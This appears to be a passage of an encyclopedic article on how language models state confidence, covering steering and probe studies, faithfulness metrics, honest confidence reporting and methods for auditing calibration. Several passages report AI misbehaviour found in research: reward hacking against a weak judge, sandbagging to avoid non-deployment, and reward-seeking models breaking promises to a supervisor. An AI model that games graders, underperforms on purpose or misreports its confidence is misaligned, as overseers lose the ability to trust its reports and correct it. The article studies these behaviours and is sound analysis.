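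If a model gives its average accuracy, a, as its confidence in every answer, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is a(1 − a), which is 0.161 when accuracy is about 20%. Llama's original scores suggest a similar accuracy. If its confidence was uninformative and 0.57 too high on every answer, then a(1 − a) would be 0.495 − 0.57², or 0.170, which gives an accuracy of 22%. The lowest ECE therefore probably comes from pushing every reported confidence towards the average accuracy. AUROC would test this more directly, but Zhao and colleagues evaluate the interventions with ECE, the Brier score and plots of accuracy against confidence.

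Strong steering lowered Qwen's stated confidence too much. At strength 0.8, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170, the same as a model that is right 17% of the time would get by always stating 0%. Always stating 17% would give that model a Brier score of 0.141. Qwen's Brier score at strength 0.5 was slightly better, at 0.130, so moderate steering kept some useful information in its stated confidence.

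The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the best settings cut ECE by 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than either intervention in all four of the paper's comparisons. It corrects stated confidence outside the model, using graded answers to fit a simple curve from stated confidence to success rate. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to outperform such corrections, and their experiment is more useful as evidence that these components affect confidence than as a way to calibrate it.

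### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A linear probe finds a direction in the space of possible activity along which the predicted quantity rises. Researchers can compare two quantities by taking the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared how pretrained models with seven to eight billion parameters represent accuracy and stated confidence. They used one prompt to ask the model only to solve a problem, and another to ask how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without trying to. They trained one probe on the model's activity at the end of the first prompt, before any answer, to predict how often the model would be right. In Qwen2.5-7B,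 activity along one direction correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated in reply to the other prompt. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Miao and Ungar infer that the network computes a good estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating confidence. The small cosine between the two probes' directions is weak evidence for this, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Activity in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine below 0.04 suggests that the probes found different directions, but not that the network actively keeps the two signals apart. Two probes can find different directions for the same quantity if the network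 stores it in several ways.

In a more demanding test, they also found ten directions for each quantity and removed them from the activity. Removing the accuracy directions left a probe for stated confidence with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and removing the confidence directions left a probe for accuracy with 72% to 96%. If the two signals were largely the same, these losses should have been much larger.

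Another of their measurements suggests a closer relationship. They computed an accuracy direction as the difference in average activity between questions the model usually got right and those it usually got wrong, and computed a confidence direction in the same way. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26, far above chance. With a joint prompt, which asked for confidence and then a solution, it fell as low as −0.63.

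Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the network treats effort as a sign of competence. But they recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reversal may come from asking the model to do both tasks rather than from the reasoning itself.

### When steering confidence damages the answers

Miao and Ungar built a steering vector by asking the model for its confidence under eleven versions of the prompt, some telling it to doubt itself and others encouraging it to trust its reasoning. They subtracted the average activity in low-confidence replies from the average activity in high-confidence replies to the same question. Without steering, Mistral-7B's mean confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 64.7%. Steering with the vector lowered it to 23.1% in one direction and raised it to 99.0%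 in the other.

Steering strongly controlled stated confidence in these runs, but the model didn't answer anything, so they don't show that its answers would stay the same. When the model wrote its confidence and solution together, steering confidence also lowered accuracy, and stronger shifts in confidence lowered it more. Miao and Ungar don't say by how much.

The loss may have had little to do with confidence. They added the vector at every token the model generated, including those in which it solved the problem. At the highest strength in the table, 0.75, the vector's length was 75% of the average activity's, compared with 6% to 15% in the main steering experiments on Gemma. A vector that long might harm problem-solving whatever its direction, and steering with a random vector of the same length would have tested this. The joint prompt also asked for confidence first, so the altered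 confidence figure was already in the context and could affect the solution.

Miao and Ungar avoid the problem by using separate runs for the solution and the confidence. A probe estimates how likely the model is to solve each problem, and a program then chooses the steering strength that should make the model state that estimate. This reduced Mistral's ECE on MATH from 0.351 to 0.033, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.360 to 0.107. But the method doesn't teach the model to assess itself. The accurate estimate comes from the probe, and a program could print it directly without steering the model.

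Steering vectors from the pretrained models also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, they could lower mean confidence from 88.4% to 38.6%. The tuned model was more confident by default, but post-training had not removed this way of changing its confidence.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

Changing an internal confidence signal can affect answers in another way if the model uses the signal to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with four models on 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. The models first had to choose an option, then saw the same questions with a fifth option that let them abstain.

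The researchers steered activity in Gemma 3 27B at the last token before the answer. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. On average across layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, while the share of all questions it got right rose from about 20% to 50% because it answered many more. If abstaining counts as an answer, the steering changed many of the model's answers.

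The steering vector may represent willingness to answer rather than an estimate of being right. The researchers built it by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best option to abstaining with questions on which the preference was weak, so it pointed away from abstention by construction. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the other four, but this doesn't settle what the vector represents, because the probability of the abstention option is nearly the same thing as the decision to abstain.

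Their statistical evidence doesn't depend on the vector. Before giving the models the option to abstain, the researchers measured the token probability of each chosen answer, after temperature scaling, and asked the models to state their confidence in a separate run. They then used these figures to predict which questions each model would later decline to answer. The last two columns of the table show how well this worked, on a scale where 0 means the predictors didn't help. Both columns also take into account question difficulty, topic and similar features.

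| Model | AUROC for correctness, token probability | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | Predicting abstention, token probability | Predicting abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

Adding stated confidence to token probability improved the prediction of abstention for every model, so stated confidence carries information about the decision to abstain that token probability doesn't. But it predicted correctness less well than token probability in every model, and in Gemma it was barely better than chance. This fits Kumaran's proposal that stated confidence follows commitment more than correctness.

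Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's activity just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be right. The information the probe detected beyond the two confidence measures predicted abstention at about chance level (AUROC 0.51). Gemma's abstention seems to depend on more than one confidence signal, but they found no sign in this experiment that it also depends on extra information about correctness.

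### Timing, prompts and model size

The two Gemma studies got different results at the token just before the answer. In the trivia experiment, activity at that token explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break after the answer. Changing the activity before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. In the abstention experiment, activity just before the answer explained 39%. The prompt could account for the difference. The abstention prompt lists four options, which the model can assess before choosing. In the trivia experiment, the model has to come up with a name, so it has no complete answer to assess until it has written one. The abstention study didn't test whether steering at this token changes stated confidence, so the model may not use the information there when it states its confidence.

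Timing also limits the comparison with Miao and Ungar, who asked for confidence before the model attempted the problem. That confidence can reflect the question's difficulty and the model's general ability, but it can't reflect an evaluation of a finished answer. The model could therefore still evaluate its answer usefully just after giving it, even if the cosine is near zero beforehand. Training that improves confidence estimates before the answer may not improve those made after it, or vice versa.

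Zhao and colleagues' finding seems to conflict with the evidence for error detection, since the components they found respond in much the same way to true and false substitutes. But the two findings may concern different stages. Zhao and colleagues measured activity just before the confidence figure, mostly in late layers, and chose cases where the model was confident in a wrong answer. An earlier evaluation at the line break could distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and later components could then raise most of the reported confidence figures. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by tracing both stages in the same model.

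Model size may also matter. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12 on its trivia questions, while the two models with three billion parameters had ECEs of about 0.5 on PopQA, but the questions and prompts also differed. Zhao and colleagues found the important components in a similar part of Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests this source of overconfidence isn't limited to the smallest models. All the interventions used open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how the largest current models compute confidence.

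Training is also harder to limit to confidence than steering is. Steering can change the activity at the line break alone, after the answer is complete, but training changes weights that also process every token of the answer. This is consistent with Jang and colleagues' finding that training only the confidence figure also changed the reasoning. In Qwen2.5-3B, Zhao and colleagues compared the ten most important components for high confidence with the ten most important for producing the answer. Their reported overlap works out to three components, and retraining those three could easily change the answers along with the confidence.

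## Whether a trained confidence report is an honest one

Even if training could change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers, the new confidence reports might not be honest. A calibration test can show that they match the model's success rates, but not why. They could match because they draw on the model's own uncertainty, or because the model has learned which topics it does badly on or what its grader rewards.

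### Calibrated, faithful and honest

A confidence report is calibrated if it matches how often answers given with that confidence are correct, and faithful if it matches the model's internal estimate of whether the answer is right. It is honest if nothing has shaped it to please or mislead the reader. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. We can judge honesty by whether the reported confidence would change if the reader wanted a different figure but the evidence about the answer stayed the same.

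These invented cases show how the standards come apart.

| Case | Success rate | Internal estimate | Stated confidence | Calibrated | Faithful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception, reported as held | 30% | 90% | 90% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same misconception, with a learned correction | 30% | 90% | 30% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poor access to the internal estimate | 70% | 70% | 50% | No | No | Yes |
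| Figure chosen because the grader rewards it | 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes | No |

The model that writes 60% after every answer is also calibrated without being faithful. On unfamiliar topics, the confidence that Yax and colleagues trained followed the consistency of the model's outputs, even where the model was reliably wrong. If we treat that consistency as the model's internal estimate, then the misconception case occurs in practice.

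The standard that matters depends on the purpose. A doctor deciding whether to act on an answer is better off with the corrected 30% than the faithful 90%. A developer who wants to know whether a model hides its doubts needs faithfulness and honesty, and good calibration doesn't guarantee either.

### Measuring faithfulness

Yona and colleagues proposed the usual measure of faithfulness in 2024, for confidence that a model expresses through its wording. Researchers estimate the model's internal confidence in each sentence, often from output consistency, and have another language model rate how decisive the sentence sounds. Both scores run from 0 to 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the faithfulness of a response with L sentences as

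F = 1 − (1/L) Σₗ |dec(sₗ) − conf(sₗ)|,

where dec is decisiveness and conf is internal confidence. A sentence with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7, whether or not it is true.

A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that is nearly always confident and always sounds certain. Yona and colleagues therefore group responses by internal confidence and give each group equal weight. If the groups cover the whole scale, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. But a model that always sounds half sure scores about 0.75, even though its wording carries no information about its confidence. A rank correlation between wording and confidence would detect this, and *MetaFaith* (2025) reports one alongside the grouped score.

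Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, apply the measure to each step of a model's written reasoning. They estimate internal confidence in three ways, and most of the resulting scores fall between 0.64 and 0.78. They call these scores moderate, which is generous given what constant wording can score. The step-level rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.45 when they estimated confidence from token probabilities, 0.21 when they also used the network's hidden activity, and 0.16 when they resampled each step. They suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal for words to match. If so, "faithful" has no meaning until we specify how internal confidence is estimated.

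Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning examples made its answers to graduate-level science questions less decisive, with the decisiveness score falling from 0.80 to 0.46. Its internal confidence, estimated partly from hidden activity, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had learned to hesitate and correct itself in writing without becoming less sure. Training had therefore changed its expressed confidence separately from its internal confidence, and made the first a less faithful report of the second.

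### The case that honesty is cheap

There is a simple argument that developers can train honest confidence reports at little cost:

1. Under a proper scoring rule, the model gains nothing by stating anything but the true probability.
2. If the confidence figure has its own reward, admitting doubt can't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has no incentive to defend a bad answer with a high figure.
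3. Developers already grade answers for other training, and separate confidence rewards have cost little accuracy.

The third premise is fairly well supported where automatic checks exist. The other two are true only with qualifications, and even together they don't ensure that the confidence report draws on the model's own estimate.

### The score depends on the grader

The proof behind the first premise applies to whatever outcome is used to compute the score. In training, that outcome is the grader's verdict, which may be wrong.

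Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right is then accepted with probability 0.2 + 0.8p, and the model scores best by stating that probability as its confidence. It would state 60% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and 20% for one that is certainly wrong. If developers test calibration with the same grader, the model's calibration looks perfect. This error is fairly harmless, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, and anyone who knows the grader's error rate can correct for it.

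Real graders tend to make systematic mistakes, such as accepting wrong answers that sound plausible or match an error in the answer key. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and a grader accepts those 50 plus ten wrong ones. One model states 100% confidence for the right answers and 0% for the wrong ones. Another has learned to predict the grader, so it states 100% for the 60 accepted answers and 0% for the rest.

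| Model | Brier score, grader's verdict | Brier score, truth | AUROC, grader's verdict | AUROC, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 0.10 | 0 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Predicts the grader | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |

Training favours the model that predicts the grader's verdicts, even though that model states complete certainty in ten wrong answers. These may also be the errors people are most likely to miss. Rewarding confidence separately from answers doesn't help, because the confidence reward still uses the grader's faulty verdicts.

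The problem is smallest where automatic checks are reliable. For medical advice, legal analysis or a summary of conflicting evidence, developers have to rely on human raters or another model to judge the answers. They could train confidence only on questions with dependable labels and hope that it generalises, but a scoring rule doesn't guarantee that it will.

### A trained report can follow a proxy

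Even with perfect labels, a model can learn to predict its success from something other than its own uncertainty. For example, it might report low confidence on questions about obscure people without using any internal signal about whether it remembers the particular person.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with signals they could measure exactly, such as the activity of a single neuron. They fine-tuned small models to report a neuron's activity on a given word. The reports correlated well with the activity on new text. But when the researchers replaced the activity with a different value while the model ran, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the signal from something correlated with it. Tang and colleagues call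 this causal bypass.

To fix this, they also altered the signal during training and rewarded the model for reporting the altered value. The reports then followed the signal much better and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers not included in the training.

In one control, Tang and colleagues switched the trained adapter on only for the report, so the model read the text exactly as it had before training. After ordinary fine-tuning, these reports still matched natural activity but followed altered activity no better than chance. The researchers infer that a report can truly depend on a signal only if training changes the network where that signal arises. If this also holds for confidence, the strictest way of protecting the answers could make the reports less faithful. That is far from certain, because their main experiments used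 models with one or two billion parameters, and confidence is not a single neuron that researchers can set to a known value.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tested the second premise on a much larger model, though with reports of misconduct instead of confidence figures. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that a model writes after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this reward applies only to the confession. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets another for the admission.

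OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have left 11% of its violations unconfessed.

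Another experiment used the same weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever the real length. Its answers got worse while the judge's scores for them improved. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

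*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happened because honesty was the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more than trying to solve the task. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time. But the model can support an honest confession by showing exactly how it cheated, and confessing earns more than denying if the judge accepts the confession more than half the time.

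By the same reasoning, training can reward concealment when misconduct is subtle. If a judge would catch a denial only 1% of the time but misunderstand an honest explanation 5% of the time, denial gets more reward on average. The argument depends on how well the judge can follow the evidence.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to state that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it more often admitted to submitting wrong answers without admitting why. Barak and colleagues describe most of these cases as borderline, but an overseer would need to know the motive most of all.

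Confessions are encouraging evidence that a separate reward can remove the incentive to cover up, but weaker evidence about confidence. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A confidence figure is supposed to warn about those unnoticed mistakes. A model can also support an admission with evidence, such as the line of code that fooled a test, but it can't support "70%" in the same way, because that figure is compatible with any single answer being right or wrong.

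### Models that track what the grader rewards

Even when a model has no incentive to defend its answer, it still has an incentive to please whoever scores its confidence report. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general tendency to do what the grader rewards. This tendency is hard to detect in ordinary tests because, when the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developers' intentions.

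To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only with a tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

The models came from early and late stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. This table shows how often they broke the promise.

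| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model from late in training was honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test that involved falsifying records showed a similar pattern. The grader's preferences also influenced harmless choices of coding style more as training went on, whereas conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed the models' behaviour by about the same amount throughout.

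The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues didn't test confidence figures, but their result undermines the assumption that a model will report honestly if the reward favours honest reports. A reward-seeking model trained with a proper scoring rule would state calibrated confidence wherever it expected its answer to be checked against the truth. It might state 95% confidence in the same answer if it expected a judge that scores assertive answers higher, as the reward models tested by Leng and colleagues do.

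The same concern applies to confessions. A reward-seeking model would confess readily during training because confessing earns reward, so a high confession rate doesn't show what the model would report if it thought the judge preferred reports of no wrongdoing.

### Does the model know anything an outsider doesn't?

Even if a model's confidence report isn't skewed towards pleasing people, it could still tell us nothing that an outside observer couldn't work out. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) compared the stated confidence of DeepSeek-R1-32B with the judgement of GPT-4o-mini, which saw only DeepSeek's written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini estimated which answers DeepSeek might give and how likely each was, and Podolak and Verma used the spread of these estimates to measure uncertainty.

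DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning. When Podolak and Verma made it reason for about 3,400 tokens, the AUROC rose to 0.851, and the reader model's was 0.841. They conclude that DeepSeek has no direct access to its own uncertainty and has to write out alternatives before it can report that uncertainty.

In a study of only one model, DeepSeek, and 270 questions, an outsider could get a confidence estimate from the written reasoning that was about as reliable as the model's own. This doesn't establish that the two measures use the same information. Their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful, and each may have used information the other lacked. DeepSeek's confidence also had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without any reasoning, which suggests the model has some access to its own uncertainty.

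Other studies that don't involve written reasoning reach similar conclusions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's 78.2%.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide a model's private knowledge of whether it will answer correctly. Models tend to get the same questions right, so an outside model can do well by predicting its own success. The researchers therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better than probes of another model's activity. On mathematical questions, they were no better. The probes read the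 activity at the end of the question, so they couldn't detect any evaluation the model makes after answering.

### Whether self-knowledge has to be private

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Otherwise, they say, relying on the self-report is no different in practice from using an external evaluator. They criticise the looser definition in Comşa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that an accurate report be causally connected to the internal state it describes. That definition would count a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever as introspecting.

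Song and colleagues are right that a confidence report learned from past results isn't introspection, but it can still be useful and honest. It doesn't have to contain private knowledge to help someone decide whether to check an answer. A model that has learned that it is unreliable on tax law can honestly give a low figure for a tax question, just as a person can admit to a bad sense of direction after getting lost often enough. Stating confidence also takes only a few extra tokens, whereas Podolak and Verma's reader, a second model, had to process thousands.

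A confidence report based on public information is easier to check for honesty, because an outsider who can estimate the same probability can notice when the model's figure is suspiciously high. When a model has private knowledge, as Ashuach and colleagues found for some facts, its report could be more valuable, but it would also be harder to check.

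## How to audit a model's stated confidence

An accuracy benchmark can't detect training that changes a model's stated confidence but not its answers. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues demonstrate this with ordinary classifiers, whose confidence is the probability they assign to the top category. One classifier predicted whether a borrower would repay a loan. They retrained it to report low confidence for applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Its accuracy on this group stayed at 94%, and its overall accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8%. A lender that sends "uncertain" cases to a slow manual review could use such a model to discourage these applicants without rejecting them.

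A good calibration score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score and was underconfident in all four question categories. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it got 34% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 46%, according to Scale AI figures reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. With accuracy that low, most of the error is almost certainly overconfidence. The article also cites an estimate that around 30% of the test's own answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, which may explain some of the error but probably not most of it.

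Developers need to measure confidence again on more than one kind of question after every round of training, even if the training was meant to improve something else.

### Seven checks

An auditor should start by fixing the questions, the wording of the request, the confidence scale, the sampling temperature and the rule for marking answers, because changing any of these can change the result.

The most direct check is to insert each of the old version's stored answers into the new version's reply and ask only for a confidence figure. When Kim and Kang reinserted models' own answers, confidence changed by at most 2.2 percentage points for any combination of model and question set, so a much larger change probably comes from the update. The auditor should compare the old and new figures for each answer, since increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. This check shows whether confidence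 has changed, but not whether the new figures are better. It also misses changes in the answers, which the auditor has to count separately.

Next, the new version answers the questions itself, and the auditor reports the expected calibration error (ECE), the AUROC and the spread of the confidence figures together. ECE can be low even when the model states the same confidence for every answer, and AUROC doesn't change when every figure is inflated by the same amount. The spread shows whether the figures vary enough for a user to act on them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for nearly all its answers. On questions where the relevant evidence was buried, it gave 26 wrong answers with a stated confidence of 60% or more, and 22 of those were stated at 90% or more. A user who double-checked only the answers below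 90% would have caught four of these 26.

Auditors also need a rule for replies without a usable confidence figure. If they drop these replies, a model can look better calibrated by refusing the hardest questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead count a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence.

Errors can cancel across topics in an overall score, so the third check is to score each topic separately, including topics far from the training data. This can expose a model that has only learned which familiar subjects it finds difficult. It can't reveal problems in topics that nobody thought to include, and its results are imprecise when a topic has few questions. The standard error of the measured accuracy is up to 5 percentage points with 100 questions on a topic and up to 16 with ten.

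In the fourth check, the auditor looks for errors the model makes consistently. The auditor asks each question ten times, finds the questions where the same wrong answer comes up at least nine times, and compares the model's confidence in those answers with its confidence in answers that are consistently right. If the two are similar, confidence probably depends on how consistent the answers are, as it did on unfamiliar topics in the experiments by Yax and colleagues. The check requires a reliable answer key, because a mistake in the key looks the same as a consistent error by the model.

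For the fifth check, the auditor replaces the model's answer and asks for confidence again. The replacements should include the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and an absurd one. If confidence hardly changes, it may depend on the question and not the answer, which is the fault ADVICE was designed to correct. If it drops only for absurd answers, it reflects little more than whether the answer is of the right kind. A larger change in confidence doesn't prove that the model can tell correct answers from wrong ones, since even the spelling of an answer affects confidence.

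Sixth, the auditor compares stated confidence with token probability, output consistency and the output of an internal probe. If stated confidence falls after an update while the other measures stay the same, the update may have changed only what the model writes. If adding stated confidence to the other measures doesn't help predict correctness, anyone with access to those measures could do without it. When the measures disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is right.

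The last check is to let the model abstain. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence target of 90%, a model that states 60% confidence and answers anyway is either misreporting its confidence or failing to act on it. Abstention rates are also worth comparing across versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for about the same net score, so the net score alone would not have shown that the model was guessing more often. But a model can also abstain out of caution, so frequent abstention doesn't prove that its internal estimates are low.

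### An update that passes on accuracy and ECE

In this invented example, a developer tests two versions of a model on 1,000 questions, 100 of them about drug interactions. The old version states 97% confidence in 700 answers, of which 680 are right, and 40% confidence in the other 300, of which 120 are right. It states 40% confidence in all 100 answers about drug interactions, and 40 of those 100 answers are right.

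The new version gives the same answers. It now states 90% confidence for the 700 answers and for the 100 about drug interactions, and 40% for the remaining 200.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Mean stated confidence | 79.9% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.001 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| Drug interactions, stated confidence | 40% | 90% |
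| Drug interactions, accuracy | 40% | 40% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy and ECE would conclude that the update was harmless or even a slight improvement. The new version's ECE is zero because 720 of the 800 answers at 90% are right, but that average combines 97% accuracy on most topics with 40% on drug interactions. The AUROC of 0.75 would also seem acceptable without the old version's score for comparison. The frozen-answer check reveals the problem because it shows that confidence in 100 unchanged answers has risen by 50 points.

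Repeating questions and substituting correct answers could also help the auditor find the cause. Suppose the model gives the same 60 wrong answers about drug interactions every time, and its confidence drops from 90% to 50% when the auditor substitutes the right ones. The new confidence figures then reflect how strongly the model favors its answers, including these 60 wrong ones. Temperature scaling or a similar correction wouldn't solve this, because it would adjust every reported 90% in the same way, whether or not the question was about drug interactions.

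### Who can run the checks

Many providers sell access to a model's replies but not to its token probabilities or internal activity. An auditor can still do most of the audit using only the replies.

| Check | What it requires | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen answers | The new version and stored answers from the old one | The developer, or an outsider who saved the answers in time |
| ECE, AUROC and spread | Replies to questions with known answers | Anyone |
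| Distant topics | The same, plus knowledge of the training data | Anyone, though often only the developer knows which topics are distant |
| Consistent errors | About ten replies per question | Anyone who can pay for the extra queries |
| Swapped answers | A way to place text in the model's reply | The developer, and outsiders where the provider allows it |
| Token probability or a probe | Logits for the first, internal activity for the second | The developer, or anyone if the model is open |
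| Abstention | Replies | Anyone |

Outside auditors can put the answer in the user's message if the provider doesn't let them write part of the model's reply. They then have to do this for every version, because chat models state lower confidence in an answer that appears to come from the user.

Checks that need only a model's replies take fairly few queries. All of ConfidenceBench took about 9,000 queries for 15 models, with three runs each. An internal probe is the hardest check for outsiders to replace, because they can't measure a model's internal activity when the provider keeps it private.

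### The case for reporting calibration everywhere

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that the obstacle to such measurements is habit, not a lack of methods. Two models that are each right 90% of the time differ greatly in usefulness if only one of them flags its errors. Most benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so their organisers need only collect a confidence figure and add a column to the results. The paper also says reviewers should treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method. It counts researchers among those harmed, because they use models to grade other models and to select training data, and often assume without checking that these models' confidence is informative.

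The proposal works best for multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code. For a long essay or a summary, it is unclear what counts as correct or which claim a single confidence figure refers to, and the paper leaves this as an open problem. The paper also describes AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems wrong for a company that sends the model's least certain answers to a human reviewer, since the company needs a good ranking and can rescale the figures itself. A benchmark that reported only ECE would also have passed the update in the example, so benchmarks should report at least one measure of discrimination as well.

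Scale AI calculates a calibration error from the confidence that models state on Humanity's Last Exam, but ranks the models by accuracy. In its February 2026 figures, the errors were 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49% for GPT-5 Pro. These are root-mean-square errors, which tend to be higher than expected calibration error (ECE) because they give extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has sections on factual hallucinations and honesty under pressure, but none devoted to calibration.

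### Recent results for frontier models

ConfidenceBench is one of the few direct comparisons of stated confidence in leading models. Its private questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and about 0.12 with more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller, recent model, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

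ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, isn't the best calibrated, but its score was the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. They also stress that five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of a random guesser who always states 25%. This doesn't prove that those models are badly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. ECE and AUROC for each model would make the comparison easier to interpret.

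Newer models still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 had the best factual recall of all the models on the AA-Omniscience benchmark but came only 15th on a measure of how often models give wrong answers instead of admitting ignorance. The two tests used different questions, so the results are compatible, but they are a good reason to check abstention as well as stated confidence.

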